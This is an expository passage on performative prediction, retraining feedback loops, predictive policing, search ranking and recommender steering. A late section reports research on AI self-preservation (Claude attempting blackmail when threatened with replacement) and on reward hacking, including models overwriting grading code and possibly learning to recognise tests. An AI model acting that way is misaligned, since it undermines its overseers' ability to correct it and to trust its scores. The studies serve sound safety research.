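The stable model's forecast is exactly right, yet the optimal model has a lower loss with a forecast that is 7 points too high. The exaggerated forecast pushes the coin's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The variance falls from 0.1875 to 0.1789, and this reduction is larger than the 0.0044 that the forecast error adds to the loss.

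Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the terms learning and steering for these two ways of lowering the loss. If φ is the model now in use and Risk(θ, D) is the expected loss of model θ on data from D, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well the new model fits current data, and the bracket measures how much deploying it changes the loss by changing the data. Moving from the stable coin model to the optimal one raises the loss on current data by 0.0069, but the resulting change in the data lowers the loss by 0.0111. A developer who tested the optimal model on existing data would reject it. If someone deployed it anyway, retraining would lead back to the stable model, with θ moving to 0.267 and then 0.253.

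If forecasts push the coin the other way, with ε = −0.2, the optimal model understates the probability instead. It forecasts 64% when the actual probability is 67%, because a higher forecast would bring the coin closer to 50%.

If heads means a borrower defaults, and a high forecast raises the interest rate, 77 of every 100 high-risk borrowers default under the optimal model, compared with 75 under the stable one. Among low-risk borrowers, 23 of every 100 default instead of 25. The bank's predictions improve because the model has widened the gap between the two groups.

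### When retraining settles down

The coin's retraining converges quickly because each round shrinks the distance to 0.25 to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in general under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in θ. It curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so any given data single out one best model.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient, which shows how the loss changes as θ changes, moves by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
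- The distribution map has limited sensitivity. Changing θ by one unit moves the data by at most L. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns after θ has been in use. Then for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ · ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = Lβ / γ

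If ρ is below 1, retraining any two models brings them closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and after k rounds the distance to it is at most ρᵏ times the initial distance. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and deploying θ makes every outcome y equal to Lθ, with L positive. For a fixed y, this loss has no curvature in θ. If θ is positive then so is y, and retraining picks θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens however small L is, even though θ = 0 is stable.

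When the loss is strongly convex and changes with the data at a bounded rate, every stable model is close to every optimal one. The distance between them is at most proportional to that bound multiplied by how strongly the data respond to the model. A bank whose customers hardly react to its model can therefore keep retraining it and lose little accuracy.

### Why thresholds break the theory

The sensitivity condition can fail when a policy uses a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70%. In a group of similar students, 80% graduate with help and 60% without. If the model predicts 60%, they get help and 80% graduate. The retrained model predicts 80%, so the next students get no help and 60% graduate. The predictions alternate between 60% and 80%, and no prediction is stable. In Simon's square, the curve jumps over the diagonal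 at the threshold.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives Wisconsin's schools as a real case of such a jump. The estimate of the effect there was too imprecise to rule out zero, but the theoretical problem arises wherever a threshold determines who gets help and the help works.

The school can escape the cycle by tossing a coin for each student and predicting either 70% or just under 70%. Half the students would then get help, 70% would graduate overall, and the predictions would be right on average.

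Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a method of this kind always works when predictions affect outcomes but not features. The predictions satisfy

|E[c(X, p) · (Y − p)]| ≤ δ

for every test c in a chosen collection, where p is the prediction and δ is a small tolerance. If c is always 1, predictions must match outcomes on average over everyone. If c is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, they must also match among girls. A predictor that passes many such tests is called multicalibrated.

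One algorithm that achieves this keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to cases like the present one, and picks the prediction that makes the total zero. If no prediction does this, it predicts 0 or 1, whichever keeps the total from growing. The errors therefore tend to cancel even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to prove the forecaster wrong. After n rounds, the final predictor chooses one of the n prediction rules at random each time it makes a prediction. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

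This answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 theorems did, because it provides a way to find the forecasts and doesn't require R to be continuous. But the guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal predictions nearly alike. Such tests cannot detect that, in the school, 60% of the students given a prediction of exactly 70% graduate, while 80% of those given a prediction just under 70% do.

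Calibrated forecasts can also be very uninformative. Perdomo constructs a case without features in which the chance of an event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 50%, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who randomizes between 50% and slightly more passes the tests and is performatively stable, but has a squared loss of about 0.25, the worst performative risk of any forecast in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either forecast would have a loss of only 0.01.

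### One stable model or a mixture

If performative effects are strong but continuous, a single stable model does exist, but finding it may be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding it is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. This places it among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient general method is known. Another of the hardest is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

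The proof uses a simple loss, ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, where deploying θ makes every data point z equal to g(θ). The best model for given data is θ = z, so a stable model must satisfy θ = g(θ). Finding stable models is therefore as hard as finding fixed points of complicated functions. The problem stays hard even when g is a linear function plus a constant. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies on retraining needs exponentially many rounds.

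A developer could try to bring ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that increases the loss's curvature γ, but this changes the problem and may remove the stable models worth finding.

Randomizing avoids the difficulty here too. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the pooled data the mixture produced. The school's coin toss is stable in this sense because its average squared loss is 0.21, the same as the loss from predicting 70%, which is the best single prediction for a pool in which 70% graduate.

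Farina and Perdomo prove that many ordinary training methods produce stable mixtures. A no-regret algorithm updates its model after each new case so that, over T rounds, its average loss is nearly as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight:

average of loss(zₜ; θₜ) ≤ average of loss(zₜ; θ′) + Regret(T)/T, for every θ′

The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. If each case zₜ comes from D(θₜ), this is almost the definition of a stable mixture, so a developer can obtain one by choosing at random among the models θ₁ to θ_T. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond to predictions. Gradient descent, the standard way to train models, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex.

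This approach can require deploying a great many models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Its algorithm needs about d · log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ is how far the mixture may be from exact stability. Each deployment rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities, and the algorithm then calculates how much weight to give each model it has tried. Making δ a hundred times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.0001, roughly doubles the number of deployments, whereas with the earlier method it could multiply the number by 10,000.

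The paper also shows that no method can do much better in the worst case when δ is small. The number of deployments needed is manageable for a risk score with a dozen inputs, but a model with a million parameters would need millions.

If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model, so randomizing is needed only when performative effects are strong or discontinuous. These results require a convex loss. With the non-convex loss 1 − (z − θ)², in some cases every mixture is at least 0.25 away from stability. The theorem does not cover neural networks in general, because their losses are generally not convex in their parameters.

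A mixture also has a practical drawback, because identical people get different treatment. At the school, a coin toss decides which of two identical students gets help. That may be fair when help is scarce, but this school could have helped both.

Researchers have made less progress on optimality. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) observes that most research has aimed at stability and that optimality requires much stricter conditions. Existing methods assume, for example, that predictions do not affect features, or that a new model only shifts or rescales the data. Even when retraining is guaranteed to converge, the performative risk can be non-convex, so a developer who keeps making small improvements may end up far from the best model.

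### Learning from people whom the model has changed

Most of this theory concerns a model's performance on the people who respond to it. A developer may also want to know how a model tested in one place will do elsewhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that a company tests on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Drivers in both places will react to its traffic forecasts.

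Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the wider population than in the sample. Suppose that at most m of the n people in the sample change in response to predictions in any round. Part of the limit is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. Another part depends on the share m/n, so a larger sample reduces it only if that share also falls. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while everyone else does the opposite, so the model would do very well in the San Francisco test and fail in the wider release.

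They conclude that changing the world trades off against learning from it. A job center that sends more of its clients to training changes more of the data it learns from, and its model has a weaker guarantee for job seekers elsewhere.

To illustrate the size of the effect, Rodemann and colleagues used German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. If predictions had caused those changes, the model's logistic loss on the wider population would exceed its training loss by at most about 0.30, with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this. The guarantee is weak, since a constant forecast of 50% has a logistic loss of 0.69. The records include no past predictions, and the researchers present the calculation only as an illustration.

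The actual error need not rise with m/n just because its limit does, since the theorems cover the worst case, in which nobody knows how people will respond. A job center that offers training to some clients at random also changes its data, but it learns the effect of the training, which it could not have learned by leaving everyone alone. So the trade-off applies mainly to changes that nobody planned or recorded in a way that would reveal their effects.

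Rodemann and colleagues advise developers who test a model on a sample of people to release the original model rather than one retrained on the changed data, because the original has the strongest guarantee. Developers can still use the changes in the sample to estimate how strongly other people will react to the model.

### Accurate predictions in a worse world

Performative risk measures only how well a model predicts, so a stable model can be harmful. Once the radiotherapy hospital refits its model to its new records, the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but the hospital keeps withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit.

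An optimal model can be harmful too. Suppose a second school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 40%. In one group, 30% will graduate without help and 50% with it. Among predictions that lead to help, one just under 40% has the lowest loss, just above 0.26. A prediction of exactly 40% leaves the students without help and has a loss of 0.22. The optimal prediction is therefore 40%, and the students get no help, because an outcome with a 30% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. In the first school, the optimal prediction is just under 70% and everyone gets help, but only because an outcome with an 80% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance.

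*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining for accuracy can produce the worst outcome for a group. In its model, people decide whether to pay towards a common good, such as protection from a disaster. If too few contribute, everyone risks losing their savings. Each person sees a forecast of what the others will do and contributes only if their contribution would bring the group up to the number needed.

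Suppose a group of 100 people needs 50 contributors to meet a target, and everyone trusts a model's forecasts of who will contribute. If the model predicts exactly 50 contributors, each of them expects 49 others to contribute, and so contributes too. The other 50 people expect the target to be met without them and don't contribute, so the forecasts come true and the group meets its target. If the model predicts 60 contributors, everyone expects enough others to contribute, and nobody does. After retraining, the model predicts no contributors. Each person then thinks a single contribution would be useless, so nobody contributes, the forecasts are perfectly accurate, and further retraining doesn't change them. Any starting number other than 50 leads to the same result, so if a coin toss decides each person's first forecast, the group ends up with no contributors about 92% of the time.

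This example shows what can happen but not how often, because real people do not all make the same calculation at the same moment. Góis and colleagues also simulated groups whose members lose trust in a forecaster after mistakes. They trained the predictor to encourage cooperation, using a known model of how people respond, and this raised welfare but sacrificed some accuracy. They regard deliberately publishing a false forecast as unethical, but point out that several different forecasts may be equally correct once published. In the group of 100, a forecast that any particular 50 people will pay comes true, and so does a forecast that nobody will. Someone has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy, and choosing the one with the better outcome also means deciding which 50 people pay.

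A developer can instead put the desired outcome into the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), a paper on predictions that affect only outcomes, describes a loss that ignores accuracy and rewards only the good outcome, Y = 1, such as graduation. The paper treats this as a case of performative prediction, but every model has the same loss on any fixed set of data, so every model is stable, including the most harmful one. Only optimality distinguishes good models from bad ones, and developers mostly don't know how to find optimal models.

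A compromise is to minimise the squared error minus λ times the graduation rate, where λ is the weight given to graduation. In the second school, helping students adds about 0.04 to the squared error and 0.2 to the graduation rate, so helping them gives the lower total once λ is above 0.2. But to trigger that help, the model must predict just under 40% for students who then graduate 50% of the time. Zezulka and Genin objected to this kind of false forecast, and the school could avoid it by adopting their proposal to predict the outcome under each option.

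Someone also has to choose λ before training starts. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* notes that trying a different loss in the existing formulations requires retraining from scratch. If the distribution map is unknown, this can require deploying more models on real students to observe the effects.

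## Feedback loops when a system learns from data it influenced

When a bank retrains a credit model on its own customers' records, it uses data that earlier versions of the model helped produce. The model can influence this data in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

In a recording loop, the model changes which facts are recorded, but not the facts themselves. If the bank lends only to people the model rates as safe, it never finds out how many of the others would have repaid. In an outcome loop, the model changes what people do, as when a high predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate and the extra cost causes a default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives both as examples of feedback in lending.

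In a selection loop, training favors some models because of how they change the world. Suppose the bank tries 20 models in 20 towns and keeps whichever predicts most accurately after a year. One model's decisions happen to be so bad for people with irregular incomes that they move to other banks. Nobody intended this, but the bank may keep that model because the remaining customers are easier to predict.

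A bank can expose a recording loop by lending to a random sample of the people its model would reject, because this shows whether they repay. To find an outcome loop, the bank can randomly alter some of the scores its loan officers see and compare what the borrowers do. To find a selection loop, the developer can change only how training chooses between models and check whether the chosen models then change the world more.

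### Police patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, so that police can decide where to patrol. If the forecasts rely on crimes that earlier patrols discovered, they depend partly on where the police have already been.

A simple model of this problem represents a city's crime records as an urn of colored balls. The urn starts with one red ball for the Northside neighborhood and one blue ball for Southside. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the neighborhood of that color. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

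Suppose that both neighborhoods have the same amount of crime and that every patrol finds a crime. Northside has a 50% chance of getting the first patrol. If it does, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so Northside's chance the next day is 67%. After another red draw it is 75%, and after two more it is 83%. The chance has no tendency to return to 50%, because the probability of adding a red ball always equals the current share of red balls.

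Over many days, Northside's share of the patrols settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one city out of five, a single neighborhood ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. An unequal starting record doesn't correct itself either. If the urn starts with 20 red balls and 10 blue ones, Northside will get two-thirds of the patrols on average, however long the process continues.

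When crime rates differ, the records exaggerate the difference. Suppose patrols find a crime on 60% of visits to Northside and 50% of visits to Southside. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the police divide 100 patrols a month in proportion to the crimes that patrols found the month before:

| Month | Patrols in Northside | Patrols in Southside | Crimes found in Northside | Crimes found in Southside |
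|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| 3 | 59 | 41 | 35 | 20 |
| 13 | 90 | 10 | 54 | 5 |

Allocating patrols in proportion to the true rates would give Northside about 55% of them every month. Instead, the ratio of Northside to Southside patrols grows by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, each month. The mix of balls in the urn shifts in the same direction but more slowly, because old balls stay in it.

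Crimes that residents report help somewhat, because residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If they report 12 crimes a month in Northside and 10 in Southside, and the police add these to their records, Northside's share of patrols settles at 65%. That is still 10 percentage points too high, because the crimes that patrols find depend on where the patrols go.

One proposed correction gives less weight to finds from places that the police visit often. When a patrol finds a crime in Northside, the police add a red ball only with a probability equal to the current share of blue balls. They do the reverse for Southside. If 75% of the balls are red, the chances of adding a ball of each color on a given day are

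red: 0.75 · 0.60 · 0.25 = 0.1125

blue: 0.25 · 0.50 · 0.75 = 0.09375

The first number in each line is the chance of a patrol, the second is the chance that it finds a crime, and the third is the chance that the police count it. The ratio of the two results is 1.2, the same as the ratio of the crime rates. This holds for any mix of balls, so the urn drifts towards the correct 55%. Coston and colleagues used the same idea, inverse weighting, for child-welfare calls.

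In this example the police would ignore nearly two-thirds of the crimes they found. They could avoid this by dividing the number of crimes found in each neighborhood by the number of patrols there. But either method needs some patrols everywhere, because a department that always goes to the neighborhood with the most recorded crime will learn nothing about the others. The correction also adjusts only for where patrols go, not for what officers do there. If officers search more people per visit in Northside, they will find more crime there even if the two neighborhoods are identical.

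The urn model describes a recording loop, because it assumes that patrols have no effect on crime. A survey asking residents about crimes they have suffered could test that assumption. In a pure recording loop, the survey results would stay the same while the neighborhoods' police records diverged. If patrols deterred crime, the survey would show crime falling where the police went, and the city would have an outcome loop as well. A selection loop could arise if the city bought whichever forecasting program best matched later patrol records. A program that sent every patrol to Northside would match them very well, because patrols would find crimes only there.

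The arithmetic shows that patrol records can diverge more and more from actual crime, but measuring that gap in a real city would require independent crime data.

### How much a search engine steers its users

Search engines can learn from clicks, but the position of a result affects how many clicks it gets. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect without needing access to a search engine's algorithm. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that, for each search, chose at random whether and how to rearrange the results before they appeared. The extension added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. In five months, the team collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google.

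On unaltered pages, the top regular result got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when it was swapped with the third. Advertisements and shopping boxes also drew clicks away. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and ads and boxes were shown too.

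The researchers use these figures to estimate Google's performative power, which is how much a platform can change outcomes for its users by changing its algorithm. Let z₀(q) be the outcome of search q under the current algorithm, and zₐ(q) the outcome under an alternative a. Then

performative power = the largest value, over all alternatives a, of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here z is 1 if the user clicks the result that Google would have put first, and 0 otherwise. Moving that result down two places changes the average of z by 0.27, so Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.27. The true figure may be higher, because Google could make larger changes than the extension did, and because any opposite changes in users' clicks cancel out in the average.

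The researchers chose this experiment because of a legal dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally or by email, so they may not be typical. But the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in Britain, which makes the result more credible.

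Whether this is a recording loop or an outcome loop depends on what the clicks are supposed to measure. The ranking changed which websites people visited, so for a shop that depends on visitors, this is an outcome loop. But moving a page up does not make it more relevant to the search, so a search engine that treats clicks as a measure of relevance has a recording problem. In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks, so retraining on raw clicks would tend to confirm any of these rankings. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. The clicks still contained some information about relevance, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did in that position.

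The experiment measured only the step from ranking to clicks. To observe a whole loop, researchers would have to follow a search engine as it retrained on those clicks and changed its rankings again.

A company can sometimes estimate the effect of its predictions from ordinary logs, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show. The quantity it needs is

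E[Y | X = x, do(prediction = p)]

which is the average outcome for people with features x if the company gives them the prediction p. A company that records only features and outcomes cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Recording the predictions may not be enough either. If the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, the logs contain no similar people who received different predictions.

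Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this problem. Rounding them can help too, because almost identical people on either side of a cutoff then get different scores, as with Wisconsin's risk labels. This approach assumes that predictions affect outcomes but don't change people's features.

Knowing how much predictions affect defaults matters when the company replaces its model. Suppose each extra 10 points of predicted risk raises the actual risk of default by 2 points. A forecast fitted to outcomes under the old model will then be wrong by 2 points for anyone whose predicted risk changes by 10.

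### Models that win by changing their users

A recommender system chooses which items, such as news articles or videos, to show people. If its developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can score better by making users' clicks more predictable, as well as by learning what they like. For example, showing inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and leave an audience with more predictable tastes.

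*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines which training methods lead models to steer their users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behavior. Some of these changes are desirable. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer. The shift becomes a problem when a model improves its score through a change that its developers did not want.

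In their terms, an incentive is present when some behavior would improve a model's score. It is hidden if the model would not learn that behavior even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A developer may therefore use a safe training method for years without knowing the incentive exists, and then reveal it by switching to another method.

They built a very small prediction problem as a test. At each step, a model predicts two random numbers, A and B, each with an average of 0. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 at the next step. If A and B otherwise have a variance of 1, the average losses are:

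| What the model always predicts | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 for A and just over 0.5 for B | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The model can lower its total loss by making a deliberately bad prediction of B.

Ordinary gradient descent does not find this trick. It adjusts each prediction according to how a small change would affect the loss at the current step. For B, the gradient is twice the amount by which the prediction exceeds the actual value, so on average the updates pull the prediction back towards 0. The benefit comes one step later, when A is easier to predict, so it is not included in the gradient for the earlier prediction of B.

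Population-based training adds an outer loop that can connect a prediction to its effect on later loss. It trains many models in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Suppose one model's prediction for B has drifted up to 0.6 by chance. Its last prediction has already made A equal to 0, so its expected loss is now 1 + 0.6², or 1.36, while models that predict 0 have an expected loss of 2. The outer loop is likely to copy it. Each model still learns only from its current loss, but the comparison between models includes the benefit of their earlier predictions.

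In the experiments, models trained without an outer loop almost never exploited the trick, while population-based training with many models often produced some that did. Larger populations were more likely to contain a model that had drifted far enough, and more frequent comparisons gave the outer loop more chances to copy it. The problem appeared even when the outer loop compared models after every step. A model that predicts more than 0.5 for B now probably did so a step ago, so it is probably already benefiting.

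An incentive can also be revealed without an outer loop. In another test, a model repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. When it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately but gained a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues trained it to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that came with it. In 10 of 30 runs, the model ended up cooperating most of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it tended to receive the reward for earlier cooperation while cooperating again, so Q-learning overestimated the value of cooperating. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions, but it shows that training a model only on immediate reward can fail to make it ignore future rewards.

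The same researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. By design, showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw used the service more. The recommenders learned to predict clicks, and population-based training selected them for accuracy. Selection raised accuracy faster. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users more quickly. A single type of user typically came to dominate within a few hundred steps.

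Users changed in this simulation even without selection, so only the extra change that selection produced is evidence of a selection loop. Recommenders from population-based training caused more change than others with the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The result also depended on the mix of users changing faster than individual users' interests did.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, which moves the models between several copies of the environment. A model that predicts 0.6 for B then moves on before it can benefit, and the next model to arrive gets the easy value of A. This cut the unwanted behavior to nearly the normal level in the small tests. The main exception was a population of ten models compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

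Context swapping did not work for the simulated recommender. The copies of the environment started with the same users but diverged, so a model that suited one copy no longer suited another. Swapping had no clear effect on how much the users changed under population-based training, and without that outer loop it mainly slowed learning. A real platform would probably have the same difficulty, because its users in different places are not interchangeable.

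Later research on preference change also considered recommenders trained directly for long-term engagement. This training rewards them for making people's preferences easier to satisfy. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley and MIT used records of simulated users to learn how preferences respond to recommendations, then predicted the shifts a new recommender would cause. They trained recommenders with a penalty for shifts unlike those that would have happened naturally, and these recommenders avoided manipulation while still keeping users engaged.

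Evidence from real users is less dramatic. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to detect slow changes, and tastes in entertainment may be easier to shift than political views.

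The Meta experiment tested for an outcome loop and could not have detected a selection loop. To detect a selection loop, a platform could choose one set of recommenders by their accuracy on a fixed set of old clicks and another by their accuracy after months of serving their own users. It would then need to measure users' interests outside the platform, because a change in clicks could come from a change in taste or from a change in what the recommender offers.

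### Training text about misbehaving AI

Language models learn from internet text, which includes novels and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on these descriptions might behave the same way when it takes the role of an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard, et al., 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against what a model's developers intend.

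Anthropic has used this idea to explain why its model Claude attempted blackmail in tests (Leistner, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, May 2026). The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*). It said that later versions of Claude stopped attempting blackmail after the company changed their training. But a new training method can remove a behavior whatever caused it, so better evidence for this explanation has to come from experiments that change only the text a model is trained on.

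Tice and colleagues ran such an experiment by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents describing AI systems that behaved badly, and the fourth from a similar mix in which the AI systems behaved well.

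The researchers then gave the models thousands of imaginary situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. They had written the artificial documents to match some of these questions, and held back the others to see whether any effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
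|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would give 50%. The extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 points, and only on the questions they matched. The filtered model's results are better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, since its rate was 14 points lower on the matched questions and 18 points lower on the others. Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the held-back questions. But the team trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the smaller gaps.

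Developers usually train a language model further to make it helpful and safe, a stage known as post-training. When the models had been through this stage and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in post-training.

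Earlier experiments at Anthropic concerned reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way that violates its purpose. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained existing models on artificial documents that discussed Claude's supposed habits without giving examples of them. In XL, the largest of a series of internal models, documents claiming that Claude often hacks rewards increased the behavior from 4.7% of responses to 9.1%, while documents claiming that it never does so reduced the rate to 3.5%. For a version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first kind of document and fell to 2.9% with the second. One of the other models showed no increase.

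The documents also increased attempts at a rarer and more serious behavior, overwriting the code that graded the model's work. After minimal post-training, the Haiku model trained on documents about reward hacking tried this in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model not trained on them. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero, but some smaller effects remained, such as a greater tendency to agree with users' political views.

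OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests whether such effects reach more realistic situations. The company trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had produced. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI, while a third skipped this step for comparison. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

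On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but by smaller margins than before. In most tests of conversation, the kind of AI a model had read about made little difference. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

In one of the conversation tests, the model could blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, which fits Anthropic's explanation. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI still did at least as well as the one trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model. The result is evidence against a general rule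 that more stories about bad AI produce worse AI, but it does not refute Anthropic's account of Claude, a different model trained on different text.

These experiments test one link in a possible outcome loop, from predictions about AI to the behavior of AI. The loop would be complete only if one model's misbehavior led to news stories and research papers that made the next model misbehave more. Researchers could test this by training several generations of models, with and without text about the previous generation, and comparing their behavior.

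If training text changes a model's answers to questions about AI but not its actions, the problem is closer to a recording loop, because the test score has changed while the behavior it should measure has not. OpenAI's results for agents look more like this. Its researchers also warn that documents about alignment might teach a model to recognize when it is being tested. Its scores could then improve even if its behavior outside tests stayed the same.

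A selection loop could begin if developers tried many mixtures of training documents and kept whichever produced the model that scored best on a safety test. This would favor documents that make models safer, but equally those that make models better at recognizing the test. Learning to predict existing text does not create such a loop by itself, because the text is already fixed.

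## Using a model of a decision maker as a decision maker

A risk score predicts an outcome and leaves a person or a rule to choose the action. A model can also predict the action itself. A model trained on grandmasters' chess games learns to predict a grandmaster's next move. If someone then plays whatever move it predicts, the model is choosing the moves. Language models answer questions in much the same way. They learn from words that people chose, and they write by predicting a next word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

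Suppose the records of an expert at work consist of actions a₁, a₂, … and the observations o₁, o₂, … that followed them. Training produces a sequence model, which estimates

P(next action | past actions, past observations)

To use a model of an expert as a policy, a program draws an action from the model's predicted distribution, carries it out, records the result and repeats. The formula for the distribution stays the same, but the past actions in it are now the model's own instead of the expert's. This matters whenever the expert acted on information missing from the records, as doctors do when they rely on impressions they never write down.

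### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

This model is a faultless predictor. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. Once the expert has opened a box, the model predicts with certainty that the box contains a prize, and it is always right.

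When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random, adds that choice to the record and predicts what is inside. Every opened box in its training data held a prize, so it again predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o its contents. The two ways of updating on an action, each up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, are

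action observed: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

action set from outside: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

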